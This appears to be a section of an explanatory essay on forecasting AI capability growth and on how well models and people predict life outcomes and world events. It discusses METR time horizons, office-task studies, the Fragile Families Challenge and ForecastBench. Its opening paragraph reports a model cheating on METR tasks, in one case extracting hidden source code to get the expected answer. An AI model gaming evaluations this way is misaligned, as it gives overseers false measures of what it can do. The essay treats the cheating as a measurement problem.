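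Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating. By September, METR (2026) was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular AI research competition and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

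In November 2026, METR published a new version of its chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

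### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public about METR's 80% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers:

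| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Even odds of an 80% horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That value was already above the public's median forecast for 2026 and just below the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Because the record cannot fall, the forecasts for 2026 look more likely to prove too low than too high.

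Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, so the experts had in effect extended the long-run trend. Their answer for eight-hour tasks is much more cautious. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours even at the start of 2030 would mean doubling only every two and a half years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them, since few people check whether a date and a growth rate agree. Doubling every seven months from the Mythos value would reach eight hours in early 2027.

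### Inferring length from difficulty

Timing people is slow and expensive, and it gets worse as tasks grow longer. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, therefore estimate how long a task would take a person from which AI models manage to do it. They use item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

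where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues calibrated them against 170 tasks that METR had already timed. On these tasks, each extra unit of difficulty is associated with about 2.26 times as much human time. A task three units harder than a ten-minute task should therefore take a person nearly two hours. By this method, the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months.

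For METR's tasks, a straight-line fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time has an R² of 0.81, meaning that length, measured this way, accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. This is good evidence that length matters for these tasks. But they range from seconds to many hours, and a high R² is easier to get over a wide range. If task lengths typically differed from the average by a factor of ten, an R² of 0.81 would mean that lengths predicted from difficulty were typically off by a factor of 2.7.

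Liu and colleagues' doubling time is only partly independent of METR's, though they present it as independent support, because their calibration uses METR's tasks and timings. On other benchmarks, their method assumes that the tasks models fail more often are the ones that take people longer, which is the relationship a forecaster would want to test. It would estimate that a puzzle most models fail takes people several hours, even if people solve it in five minutes. Liu and colleagues compared their estimates with human ones where these existed, including the rough time bands for SWE-bench Verified, and report good agreement. But that benchmark also consists of self-contained software problems, so the agreement is little evidence that the method works for office tasks.

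### Messy work

METR has looked for similar trends outside its own task suite, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of these are weaker. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasters can therefore apply software's growth rate to other fields more safely than its horizon lengths. If horizons in another field are 64 times shorter than in software, that field is six doublings behind, which is two years if horizons double every four months and three and a half years if they double every seven.

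Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score all of them, and none requires the model to work with or against anyone else. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently. Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph* that METR's researchers pointed out these differences themselves. The researchers also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

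Nathan Witkin's other main objection is that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This affects the estimated horizons more than their trend. If METR's testers take twice as long as real employees on every task, all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time is unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length. That is quite possible, since knowing a project well probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

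Success rates can be much lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October 2026, the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So in October, agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, although METR had put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February. The models, tasks and standards differ, but a gap this large suggests that METR's horizons are too long to apply directly to a company's own work.

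Success rates varied more with the kind of work than with task length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, a gap of 54 percentage points. The gap between the two length bands was 11 points. Task length may account for part of the 54-point gap if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do on real research. He argues that the gap is also widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, a forecaster can't get realistic horizons by dividing METR's by a constant. Still, progress on messy work isn't slow, since success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled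 in seven months.

METR's November tests included work that depends on judgement. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person can score an argument far faster than she can write a large program, so AI falls short on the shorter of these two tasks.

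### Office tasks

The largest test of the link between task length and AI success covers nearly every kind of office work. Mertens and colleagues took the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation and kept those that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up enough to save at least 10% of the time they take. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 attempted them.

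People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written them. They also estimated how long each task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, even if it was only just good enough. They gave 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks, most of which would take a person one to ten hours.

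Models produced an acceptable answer 60% of the time, and task length made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic curve as METR. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. Starting from a 60% success rate, a fall of 0.27 lowers success to 53%, while a fall of 1.08 lowers it to 34%. In about half of the occupation groups, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of length. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, but longer legal tasks did not appear to be harder than short ones.

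The two slopes lead to different kinds of forecast. When the curve is steep, progress looks like a crashing wave, and AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. When it is flat, progress looks like a rising tide, and success rates improve a little on tasks of every length. For office work of this kind, a forecaster should predict how the success rate will change rather than when AI will become able to do day-long tasks.

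Horizons can also mislead when the curve is flat. Raising the log-odds of success by 0.27 multiplies the horizon by ten on the office curve, but by only 1.8 on METR's. The office data therefore give a doubling time of 2.7 months, even though the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate for this reason.

They considered several explanations for the difference from METR. METR's suite includes very short tasks, but leaving these out changes its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Mistakes in people's estimates of task length would flatten the office curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the gap more likely comes from differences in the tasks themselves, since most of METR's have definite right answers.

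Subject matter alone doesn't explain it, because their slope for computer and mathematical occupations is also flat, at −0.29. The format of the test may matter more. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and each answer could have at most 700 words. A report may take an employee two days because she has to find the figures, ask colleagues and revise drafts. Supplying the figures and limiting the answer to two pages removes most of that work. METR's agents, by contrast, have to carry out every step themselves, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones.

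OpenAI's research tasks provide a rough check. In October, success on them fell from 46% to 35% when task length doubled. METR's overall slope predicts a fall to 38%, the steeper GPT-5 curve a fall to 33%, and the office slope a fall to only 44%. Where agents do the work from start to finish, length therefore seems to matter about as much as METR found.

If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to do most of these office tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, and better than an average worker 78% to 91% of the time. They regard these figures as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may become too expensive to sustain. In their data, the best models never reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes up to the third quarter of 2025, which is another reason to think Ngo's ten-minute prediction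 failed.

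## Predicting what will happen in a person's life

A quick task can still be hard, such as guessing whether a prisoner will reoffend, which may take a parole board only a few minutes. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk at MIT, Narayanan divided AI tasks into three categories by how accurate he expects AI to become at them.

| Category | Examples | Reason | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
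| Perception | Recognising faces, transcribing speech, diagnosing disease from scans | There is a definite right answer, since two photographs either show the same person or don't | Fast, with AI already at or above human accuracy |
| Automating judgement | Detecting spam or hate speech, grading essays | Reasonable people disagree about the right decision | Steady, but never to perfection |
| Predicting social outcomes | Predicting reoffending, job performance or which children are at risk | Nobody can know the future | Little or none, however much data developers use |

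Narayanan called this division crude but useful. He overstated how well AI reads medical scans, since it has matched radiologists on single findings but not on the whole range of images. His reason for pessimism about social outcomes, that the future is hard to predict, is too broad, because astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A forecaster needs to know how far the available information determines a particular outcome.

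He also made the narrower, testable claim that, for social outcomes, AI is not substantially better than scoring people by hand on a few features. One of his examples is COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS has 137 features and was right about 65% of the time. A regression that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences was right about 67% of the time. Both figures may overstate how well the tools predict reoffending, because the data record new arrests rather than new crimes, so a model can score well partly by predicting whom the police will arrest.

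### Two sources of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split a model's average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is the data the model has about a person, Y is what happens to that person, and f(X) is the prediction. E[Y | X] is the average outcome among all people with the same X. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which exists because people with the same X have different outcomes. The second is the learning error, which exists because f(X) differs from E[Y | X]. A better model or more training cases can reduce only the learning error.

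Suppose 100 of 1,000 families will be evicted next year. A forecaster who knows nothing else should give each family a 10% chance of eviction. Of the 200 families that are behind on rent, 60 will be evicted, compared with 40 of the other 800. Half of the families that are behind have savings, and only 10 of those 100 will be evicted.

| What the forecaster knows | Best possible predictions | Irreducible error | Highest possible R² |
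|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual families | 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0 |
| Who is behind on rent | 30% if behind, 5% otherwise | 0.080 | 0.11 |
| Also who has savings | 50% if behind without savings, 10% if behind with savings, 5% otherwise | 0.072 | 0.20 |

R² is the proportion by which the predictions reduce squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. If a model had data only on rent and assigned a 40% chance instead of 30% to families that were behind on rent, it would add a learning error of 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.002.

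Learning about the families' savings lowers the irreducible error, even though the families haven't changed. Irreducible error therefore depends on the information available for the prediction, and its presence doesn't show that an outcome is inherently random.

A prediction can also be useful when R² is low. In the second row, R² can't exceed 0.11, yet families that are behind on rent are six times as likely to be evicted as the others. A charity could use that difference to decide which families to call first, but a court could not use it to establish that a particular family will be evicted.

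### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the most thorough test of how well researchers can predict such outcomes, the Fragile Families Challenge, and described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine, and had also tested the children, visited their homes and questioned their teachers. The resulting dataset had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

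The study had just collected data at age 15, which outside researchers had not yet seen. The organisers chose six outcomes from these data and gave participants the results for half of the families to train their models on. They used another eighth for a public leaderboard and kept the last three eighths secret as a holdout set until the competition ended. The holdout set was important because a model with thousands of variables can fit its training families almost perfectly by memorising chance patterns in their data. Some entries had an R² near 1 on the training families and near 0 on the holdout families.

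In 2017, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best results.

| Outcome at age 15 | How the study measured it | Best R² on the holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Caregiver's answers about 11 problems, such as unpaid bills or going hungry | 0.23 |
| School grades | Child's own report of grades in four subjects | 0.19 |
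| Grit | Child's agreement with four statements about perseverance | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Eviction | Whether the family had been evicted for non-payment since the interview at age nine | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Layoff | Whether the caregiver had been laid off since that interview | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Job training | Whether the caregiver had taken part in job training since that interview | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Grades ran from 1 to 4. Predicting the average grade for every child gave a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of about 0.65 grade points, and the best model reduced this to about 0.59. For eviction, the best model lowered the Brier score only from about 0.056 to 0.053.

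These R² values do not reliably show which outcomes are easier to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the yes-or-no outcomes range in frequency from 6% for eviction to 23% for job training, which makes their R² values hard to compare.

The organisers also ran a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best of the 160 entries did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse. *Predicting Layoff among Fragile Families* (Ahearn and Brand, 2019) found that a model based on earlier social science research was not substantially worse at predicting layoffs than the best machine learning entry.

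The results support Narayanan's claim, although a regression on four variables is not quite the same as a score that someone could add up by hand. They also suggest that the choice of method mattered little. The teams used many techniques, but even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Every team found the same families hard to predict, particularly those with unusually high or low grades and those that had been evicted. Combining the entries barely improved the predictions.

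But the teams also shared the same limited data. Only 1,165 of the training families had a recorded grade average, so the models had about 11 variables for every child they could learn from. About 73% of the entries in the dataset were empty, partly because families missed interviews or skipped questions that did not apply to them. The organisers also removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. If every team had too few cases to learn from, their predictions could be similar and poor even if the variables contained much more information about the outcomes. The Challenge therefore measured how well people could predict with these data in 2017 but did not separate irreducible error from learning error.

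### Why the grades were hard to predict

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to investigate the children's grades. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. The main interviewer did not know a child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

The researchers found three sources of irreducible error. One was that some important events happened after the last data collection at age nine. The model predicted a grade average of 3.06 for a girl they call Bella, but she reported 1.50. Her father had died, her mother had become depressed, and Bella had begun to struggle at school. Charles had a grade average of 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, for a less dramatic reason. He attended an online school, and in the term that counted he was working in the basement, where he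 often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

The study had not collected other information that existed by age nine. For example, Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

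The study had also measured some things too coarsely. At age nine, Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her average was 1.25, and the prediction was 2.71.

These stories are plausible, but they are weak evidence of how much each source matters, because a family that knows how a child's schooling went can usually find a reason for it. Other children lose a parent without their grades falling, so even a model that had known about the death of Bella's father might not have predicted 1.50. The interviews are better evidence that the study did not overlook a few decisive questions, since the researchers looked for such questions and didn't find any.

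They also explain why learning error could be large. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables down to 1,000, and the model included only the effect of each variable and each pair of variables, it would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Collecting more variables reduces irreducible error but gives the model more to learn, so it may make predictions worse.

Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy in most predictions from long-running surveys. They expect higher accuracy when an outcome changes slowly, so that its past value is a good guide, or when the interval is very short, such as a day, which leaves little time for unexpected events.

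### Danish registers and German life histories

Government records cover far more people than surveys do. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) trained a model called life2vec on Danish records of about six million people. The researchers turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 into a dated sequence of events, which the model processed much as a language model processes text. The model first learned to fill in missing events and to recognise whether a sequence was in the right order. The researchers then trained it to predict whether people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years.

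They measured accuracy with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and yes-or-no outcomes. Their version corrects for people whose outcomes are unknown, such as emigrants. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the alternatives, which included actuarial life tables, logistic regression and older kinds of neural network.

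Savcisens and colleagues conclude that, in contrast to the Challenge, accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed data. The contrast is smaller than this suggests. Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the share of variation the predictions account for, and life2vec's 0.41 squared is about 0.17. That is close to the best R² for school grades, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. Death also differs from most social outcomes because serious illness often precedes it. Life2vec did better for people with more health events on record, as we would expect if much of its success came from recognising who was already ill.

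The model also predicted answers to four questions about extraversion, such as whether a person speaks on behalf of a group. It beat an older neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. The researchers attribute much of the model's versatility to the dataset.

Text can also be informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958, and its full title describes the predictions as "close to or better than genomics or expert assessment". Estimating cognitive ability from an essay is closer to perception than to forecasting, because the essay directly displays some of that ability. Predicting how far a pupil will go in education is a forecast, but past results are often a good guide to the next one, as in the first of Lundberg and colleagues' exceptions.

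The best evidence that method matters comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained a language model with 24 billion adjustable settings on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Each history lists events such as finishing an apprenticeship, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. The researchers cut each history off at a random point and asked the model what would happen next and at what age.

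| Model | Right event | Right event at the right age | Average error in age when the event was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost (a standard method that combines many decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than XGBoost at predicting the next event, but it was more than twice as likely to get both the event and the age right. The second gap looks so large partly because a prediction that is off by one year counts as a complete miss.

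This improvement may come from what the language model had already learned from text. Lundberg and colleagues argued that a model trained on few cases needs a lot of outside knowledge, and they saw no sign that experts had such knowledge about the course of people's lives. A language model doesn't need survey data to learn that an apprenticeship tends to lead to a vocational certificate. If this is why LifeSentence did better, some of the error in earlier work was learning error that a better method could remove.

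But many of the events are fairly easy to predict. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end. When death was the next event, LifeSentence predicted it only 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for XGBoost. When researchers asked when a particular kind of event would happen, however far in the future, the average error rose to 4.23 years.

### Whether the limit is in the world, the data or the method

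Narayanan said in his talk that there had been no real improvement in predicting social outcomes. LifeSentence's results make this hard to defend as a general claim, since its gain in timing over logistic regression is too large to dismiss. His narrower claim about reoffending, job performance and children at risk is easier to defend, because none of these newer studies tested a short hand-scored list against a modern model on those predictions. According to Fortune, he has since said that his criticism is aimed at high-stakes predictions about people and largely does not extend to generative AI.

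For the six outcomes in the Challenge, the data and the passage of time seem to be bigger obstacles than the choice of algorithm. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the data needed for good predictions are often impossible to collect. For example, no survey when Bella was nine could have recorded her father's later death. But a school that updated its prediction every term could have taken the death into account. Part of the apparent unpredictability therefore comes from predicting six years ahead.

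A forecaster can get some idea of the remaining learning error by training the same model on larger and larger samples. If accuracy is still rising at the largest sample, more cases would probably help. If it has levelled off, most of the remaining error is likely to be irreducible with those variables, or the model is too simple to use them. New kinds of data or more frequent updates can usually be expected to improve predictions of life outcomes more than a new model applied to the same survey.

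### When the data contain the answer

Some predictions look accurate only because the answer has leaked into the input. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, used doctors' own antibiotic prescriptions.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 60 of them and prescribe antibiotics, and they also give antibiotics to 40 patients who don't have it. A program that flags everyone on antibiotics has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of about 96%. These figures look good, but the doctors are already treating every patient the program flags. It finds none of the 40 cases they missed, where they needed a warning.

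Epic's tool also had other inputs, so it was not as useless as this program. But a past prescription reflected a doctor's suspicion, and the validation gave the tool credit for what the doctor had already suspected. Testing on held-back patients does not reveal such a leak, as with the X-rays from the portable machine. The evaluator has to check when each input became available and whether it depended on someone already suspecting the answer.

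Leaked information is especially tempting to use in medicine and social work, where professionals record their suspicions as they act on them. It can make an outcome look much more predictable than it is when someone has to decide.

### From predictions to decisions

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and decide how to treat them based on that prediction. Developers usually justify these systems by their accuracy, but the paper argues that this justification tends to fail, and several of its objections are about accuracy itself.

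One problem is that social outcomes are hard to predict, and the Challenge is important evidence of this. Another is distribution shift. A tool may also accurately predict the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. People may change their behaviour once they know what a system measures, so an input that used to be informative no longer is.

Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision, because the data record what happened under past decisions, not what would happen under different ones. For example, a city might give rent grants to the families most likely to be evicted. Some of these families may owe so much that a grant would only delay the eviction, while a smaller grant could keep a family at moderate risk in its home. To choose well, the city would need to predict the effect of a grant on each family, which is a different task from predicting eviction.

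The main problem with this argument is that officials who reject a model still have to decide, and their own predictions may be worse. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges with a machine learning model in bail decisions could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 40% without increasing crime. The estimate doesn't come from an experiment, and it depends on guesses about what detained defendants would have done if released. But it shows that a model can be far from accurate and still improve on current practice.

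Narayanan accepts that simple formulas often predict better than experts, partly because an expert may judge the same case differently on different days. Instead of a complex model, he prefers a short scoring rule, such as the penalty points on a driving licence, which drivers can check for themselves.

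## Forecasting elections, wars and other world events

Elections and wars depend partly on events that nobody can foresee, but some people have excellent records at forecasting them. The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

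Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting would still hold if AI matched the best human forecasters. It would be wrong only if AI became meaningfully better than them, and the two didn't specify how much better that would have to be.

### The limit on accuracy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that computers far surpass people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. They think irreducible error limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that people are already "essentially near that limit".

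As with evictions, even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would have a Brier score above zero. If the chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse. It would take about 340 independent questions like this one for the expected gap between their average scores to reach two standard errors.

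One surprising result is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied a 70% chance that Darline Graham would win a Senate seat in South Carolina in the US midterm elections of November 2026. People on these prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Graham lost, which gives the markets a squared error of 0.49 for that race. But candidates with a 70% chance should lose three times in ten, so her loss doesn't show that the price was wrong.

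### How a language model makes a forecast

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models with extra software that guides them through several steps:

1. **Retrieval.** The software searches for recent news and data, because the model's training ended before the events in question.
2. **Drafts.** The model reasons about the question and gives a probability. It does this several times, or several different models each do it once.
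3. **Aggregation.** The software combines the drafts, often by taking the median. If five drafts give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the median of 7% ignores how extreme the last one is, while the average would be 11%.
4. **Recalibration.** Developers can correct a bias that shows up in past forecasts. If events to which the system gave 80% happened only 70% of the time, they can lower its future 80% forecasts to 70%.

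Finding the information for a forecast can take a lot of work. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels.

For the drafts, Metaculus gives all its own bots the same prompt. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to a "no" and one that leads to a "yes". The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

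Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a system from the company FutureSearch. The system had to estimate the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, mainly because halving the rate would require several unlikely things to happen together, such as effective protection against more than 200 viruses and many people using it to prevent a mild illness.

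It is unclear how much the extra software contributes. One of Metaculus's own simple bots won its bot tournament in early 2025, but none of its simple bots reached the top ten in spring 2026, which suggests that other developers had found useful additions. But eleven of Metaculus's bots used the same model with different search tools, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that any differences between their scores could have been noise.

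### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the benchmark that most directly compares AI with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions about world events, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. As Epoch AI points out, nobody knows the answers when the models respond, so the answers can't be in their training data.

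The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering new ones since. Comparing raw Brier scores would be misleading because one set may be easier than another, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. If the price implies 80%, a forecaster says 90% and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench has to estimate their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

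In 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

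For Cassi, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in that direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, so the Forecasting Research Institute's wording, "likely parity", is suitably cautious. The institute also warned that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

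On market questions alone, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas looking up a lot of numbers helps with dataset questions.

### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. In that exercise, the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

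Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and that about eight of them answered each question. Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16. This seriously weakens ForecastBench as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was specifically about teams.

The comparison has also been unfair to AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected in 2025 that the paper compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection is weaker now that the leading systems combine several models.

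Good Judgment's other main complaint is about the questions. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, resemble dataset questions. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, and those with known outcomes so far are mostly short-term. Developers also know which databases the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, but the superforecasters could not. A system could forecast temperatures and share prices very well without being good at forecasting wars.

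### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives participants the market price for each market question from ten days before forecasts were due. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment argues that such a model may get a decent score without forecasting anything itself.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated the score that copying would earn. The scores below are on the Brier Index, which converts the adjusted Brier score to a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100.

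| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better to copy the price than to use their own judgement. But copying can't explain Cassi's score, which is 5.7 points higher than copying would have produced. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so the comparison with Cassi is fair in this respect.

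Dominus also tested whether each of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, two did significantly better: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Chance alone could produce about two such results among the 90 or so forecasters who weren't clearly worse than the market. But others had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less convincing explanation.

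The tests are a little stricter than Dominus implies. He says participants were compared with the market price they saw, but ForecastBench compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due. Across 3,175 questions, the price they saw had a Brier score of 0.084 and the later price had a score of 0.077. A forecaster could therefore do slightly better than the price in the prompt and still count as losing to the market. More importantly, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have known answers, which is far too few to detect small differences.

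According to Good Judgment's summary, the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions with the market's. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the superforecasters' squared error was 0, while the market's would be only 0.0064 at a price of 92%. That difference is too small to show much about judgement. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance to something that doesn't happen has a squared error of 1.

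### Back-tests

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers test AI on questions whose answers are already known. They choose a model whose training ended before the event and restrict its searches to older pages. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claim from such tests that language models beat superforecasters, but many of these papers report problems with leaked information. Metaculus does not consider these results conclusive.

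Leaks are easy to miss. A news page with an old date may contain a later update, or a search engine may rank pages by what turned out to be important. Like the antibiotic prescriptions in Epic's sepsis tool, the leaked information would not be available when someone needed the forecast. If the answer leaked on one question in five, and the model's error on those questions fell to zero, a Brier score of 0.101 would fall to about 0.081, enough to close the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025.

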